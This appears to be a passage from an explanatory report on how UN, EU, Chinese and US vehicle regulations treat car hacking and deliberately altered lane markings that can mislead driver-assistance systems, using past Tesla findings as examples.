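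Adding a safeguard can make accidents more likely. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the curve and the distance to the vehicle ahead, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding command limits and the emergency brake lowered that figure to 52%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the brake, which overrode the driver's attempts to steer back into the lane.

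## What do regulators require of manufacturers?

In markets that apply the UN's vehicle rules, including the EU, manufacturers must protect cars against hacking, monitor for attacks after the sale and fix serious flaws. Their duties are much less clear when someone tampers with the road, because the UN's list of cyber threats doesn't mention altered lane markings. A lot therefore depends on how seriously the manufacturer rates the risk.

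These markets use type approval, in which a government authority checks a vehicle model against the rules before the manufacturer may sell it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognize each other's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own cars, and the regulator intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem.

### Regulation 155 and break-ins

The main cybersecurity rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers almost any road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, it has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

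A manufacturer must pass two assessments. The first covers the company, which must have procedures for finding risks, testing vehicles and responding to attacks, together called a cybersecurity management system. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. The second covers the vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The approval authority checks the documents and also tests a vehicle, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. The procedure published by the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has a separate report form for each assessment.

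An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. It covers most of the steps in the break-ins described earlier.

| Step in an attack | Matching threat in the annex | Response in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining root access to a car's computer | An unprivileged user gains privileged access | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access |
| Sending forged messages on the CAN bus | Malicious internal messages | Measures to detect them "should be considered" |
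| Sending a diagnostic command to turn the wheel | Malicious diagnostic messages | The vehicle must verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Getting past the gateway | Circumventing network separation | Good practice in system design |
| Installing altered firmware | Compromised update procedures | Secure update procedures |
| Misusing a carmaker's online service | Unauthorized internet access to servers | Security controls on the servers |

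The responses are broad. The annex doesn't require code signing by name, and it doesn't require a separate controller that limits the steering. In 2019 the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the group had not aimed to specify technical solutions or list all risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Broad wording lets manufacturers adopt better defences without waiting for a new regulation, but one authority may accept a defence that another would reject. To limit such differences, authorities must use a common database to share their assessment criteria and the approvals they grant with one another.

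### How manufacturers rate a risk

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a method for the risk assessment. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021, appears only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. VicOne, which sells automotive security products, describes the standard as widely used to meet the regulation.

Applied to the gamepad attack, the standard's method would work roughly like this:

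1. The manufacturer identifies something worth protecting, such as the steering command.
2. It describes a threat, such as an intruder changing the steering angle.
3. It rates the possible harm to safety, finances, the operation of the car and privacy.
4. It traces the routes an intruder could take and rates how feasible each one is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment required.
5. It combines harm and feasibility into a risk level, then decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

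A steering takeover would rank near the top for harm, but its feasibility is harder to rate. The 2017 attack on Tesla required an unreported kernel flaw and good knowledge of several of the car's computers, so a manufacturer could have rated it difficult. An attack becomes much easier, though, once someone publishes the method or sells a device that carries it out, as happened with car theft through the headlight wiring. Regulation 155 therefore requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current.

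### Duties after the sale

After a car is registered, its manufacturer must continue to monitor it for attacks and new flaws, and must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. The vehicle type must also have a "data forensic capability", meaning it provides the data needed to analyse an attack. That could make a hijacked Autopilot computer easier to recognize after a crash, but the regulation doesn't list what the car must record. The annex lists the deletion of event logs as a separate threat.

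These duties continue after production stops, until no vehicle of that type is still in operation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what should happen when a manufacturer goes out of business and can no longer fulfil them.

The regulation sets no deadline for repairs, but a manufacturer must show that its procedures will deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with flaws that require a response. Two carmakers needed two hours to repair their online services, and Volkswagen's ID.4 updates have taken roughly 18 months, but neither period would clearly mark the limit of what is reasonable. The manufacturer also decides, using its own rating system, which flaws require a response.

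At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the authority, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. The regulation does not require manufacturers to publish these reports, so outsiders can't use them to check a company's claims.

Manufacturers must also show how they manage risks from suppliers. This requirement is relevant to the Nissan Leaf case, in which Bosch's security team said that Nissan had not told it about flaws in a unit Bosch had made. The regulation sets no deadline for informing a supplier, but an authority could ask why the manufacturer's procedures had failed.

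If a company no longer meets the requirements for its management system, the authority must withdraw the certificate. It may also withdraw a vehicle type's approval, without which the manufacturer cannot keep selling that type. The regulation sets no fines. Its effect on sales has been visible mainly in older models. Porsche, for example, stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car had not been designed to meet the new rules.

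### Regulation 156 and software updates

An over-the-air repair can change a function that an authority has already approved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021, covers this problem. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, a manufacturer must be able to prove which software version runs on which vehicle type and whether an update affects the approval.

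Manufacturers identify the software relevant to an approval with a number that anyone checking the car can read from it. *Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, from the testing company UL, gives steering software under Regulation 79 as an example. If Tesla changed how hard Autosteer may turn the wheel, it would have to check whether the steering approval still covered the car. A change that only fixes a security flaw would usually not affect the approval, so the manufacturer could release it sooner.

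Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to protect updates against tampering. This requirement and the entries on updates in Regulation 155 make it hard to sell a new car without something like the code signing that Tesla introduced in 2016.

The Council of the EU listed almost a hundred UN regulations that the vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, but did not include Regulations 155 or 156.

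### China and the United States

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and is due to cover types approved earlier from 1 January 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it is more specific about the car itself, with technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data.

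The United States has no federal safety standard that tests a car's cybersecurity. The main legal power is the recall. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and repair the vehicle free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The law covers security flaws as well as mechanical defects, which is why it could be used for the Jeep in 2015. But a recall can happen only after someone has found a flaw in cars already on the road.

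Everything more specific is voluntary. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance recommends many of the practices that Regulation 155 requires. In July 2026 the agency began updating its separate guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including ones on remote assistance, crashworthiness and work zones, but none devoted to cybersecurity. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

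Federal policy is moving towards fewer requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text from its safety standards. The agency has also asked to reinstate a streamlined form of crash reporting for Level 2 and automated systems. NHTSA says the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

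The Commerce Department's binding connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bans certain connectivity hardware and software, as well as software for automated driving at Level 3 and above, from companies with links to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The rule is meant to prevent foreign governments from using suppliers to gain access to American cars. It doesn't require security testing of the permitted products, so a carmaker could comply and still sell a car with the flaws that Keen Security Lab found in the Tesla.

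### Does any rule cover a manipulated road?

In a few places, the annex to Regulation 155 comes close to covering manipulated roads. It lists false satellite signals, so a manufacturer must consider attacks like FusionRipper, which moves a car by shifting its estimated position. It also lists "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor", which could arguably include putting stickers in front of a camera.

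The rest of the entry suggests a different reading. It is grouped with threats that involve physical manipulation of the vehicle, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The recommended response is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which doesn't help against someone who never touches the car. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components." A camera is an electronic component, but it's debatable whether a sticker on the road is a cyber threat.

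A manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and an authority could use this phrase to ask about stickers. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a listed threat, but for an unlisted one it would first have to argue that the risk was relevant. Tesla dismissed the risk from stickers in 2019.

Two further industry documents cover systems that make mistakes although nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls for developers to look for conditions that make a working system dangerous, such as worn markings or glare. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of machine learning in vehicles, including its training data. A developer following them should test a lane detector on shadows and tyre marks like those in the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues. But ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards, which were written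 mainly with break-ins in mind. Safety engineers are therefore clearly responsible for dealing with a stray strip of tape on the road, but there may be nobody responsible for dealing with one placed by an attacker.

### Rules for driver assistance

The UN rule most relevant to Autosteer is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems. It took effect on 22 September 2024, and a first series of amendments followed on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025).

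According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the rule, manufacturers must demonstrate their safety management to the authority every three years and report on the system's operation every year until production ends. A proposed amendment from 2026 also describes mandatory reports of safety-critical occurrences (GlobalAutoRegs). These duties could alert an authority to a crash caused by a false lane, but a report would help only if the manufacturer noticed that the lane was false. None of these duties requires testing with altered lane markings.

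The responsible working party adopted a further draft in January 2026 and sent it to the vehicle forum for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but objected that longer hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Better monitoring helps against fake-lane attacks by keeping drivers' eyes on the road, but longer hands-off driving makes the attacks more dangerous because drivers take longer to correct a swerve when their hands are off the wheel.

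### Rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognize each other's type approvals, and the other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States.

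Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, which counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027. The other version doesn't bind American carmakers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating such a regulation into national law or explain why it can't.

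The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on-road monitoring and safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Whether a car has to cope with false lane lines will therefore depend heavily on what the manufacturer puts in its safety case and what the authority asks about it.

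An authority would have good reason to ask. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security company's summary, describes the benchmark as a competent human driver and says the system is expected to prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. A competent driver would not follow a few stickers into oncoming traffic. The manufacturer could still argue that this kind of sabotage is not reasonably foreseeable, since nobody has confirmed a case on a public road.

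Draft guidance on the new rules would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat they identify against a safety-relevant ECU, even if no one has compromised the ECU yet (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). This would lower the threshold for reporting break-ins, but would probably do little about stickers that mislead lane detection, because they leave every ECU working as designed.

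Regulators have begun to discuss machine learning as a separate topic. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether driving systems built as a single neural network need separate requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to reconstruct an accident. The Netherlands presented a plan to regulate how companies manage data, training and changes to a model, instead of setting test procedures for particular AI products (GlobalAutoRegs). Under that plan, a mandatory test with misleading lane lines would be unlikely.

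The most explicit requirement, in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, is that high-risk AI systems must be protected against adversarial examples and poisoned training data, where appropriate. But most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so for now manufacturers have no separate duty under the Act to test lane detectors.

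NHTSA's 2022 guidance, which is voluntary, contains the clearest official reference to manipulated scenes. It recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause machine-learning systems to make false detections.

### The 2019 findings under today's rules

The table shows how Regulation 155 would probably apply if Tencent Keen Security Lab reported the same findings today about a car approved under that regulation.

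| Finding | Duty to fix it? | Duty to report it to the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw gives root access to the Autopilot computer | Yes, within a reasonable time | Yes, with the yearly monitoring results |
| An intruder changes the steering angle in genuine messages | Yes, but closing the flaw that lets the intruder in may be enough | Yes, as above |
| A pattern on a television starts the wipers | No clear duty | No clear duty |
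| Visible patches hide a real lane line | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Small stickers lead the car towards the oncoming lane | Only if the manufacturer or authority considers it a relevant risk | Only on the same condition |

The first answer assumes that the manufacturer rates the flaw as one that needs a response. Any other rating would be hard to justify for a flaw that gives root access to the computer that steers the car. Tesla had already fixed this flaw when the lab published its report, so an authority would mainly have wanted to know when the company learned of it.

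Tesla's 2019 reply discussed only the flaws that let an attacker in. Regulation 155 requires the risk assessment to cover how the car's parts interact, so an authority could ask whether the company had also considered what an intruder can do with the steering. The authority could not insist on a particular solution, such as a separate controller.

Manufacturers' duties under Regulation 155 apply only to vehicle types approved under it, so they would not benefit the Model S that the lab tested, which was built before the regulation existed.

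In the United States, a manufacturer's obligations after either the break-in or the sticker attack would depend on whether the car had a safety defect. The Jeep recall is a useful precedent for the break-in, although the manufacturer never accepted that the flaw was legally a defect. For the sticker attack, NHTSA would have to show that the risk was unreasonable even though a driver was supposed to be supervising. The agency is examining a similar question in its investigation of FSD, which is whether drivers had enough time to react when cars made mistakes on unaltered roads.
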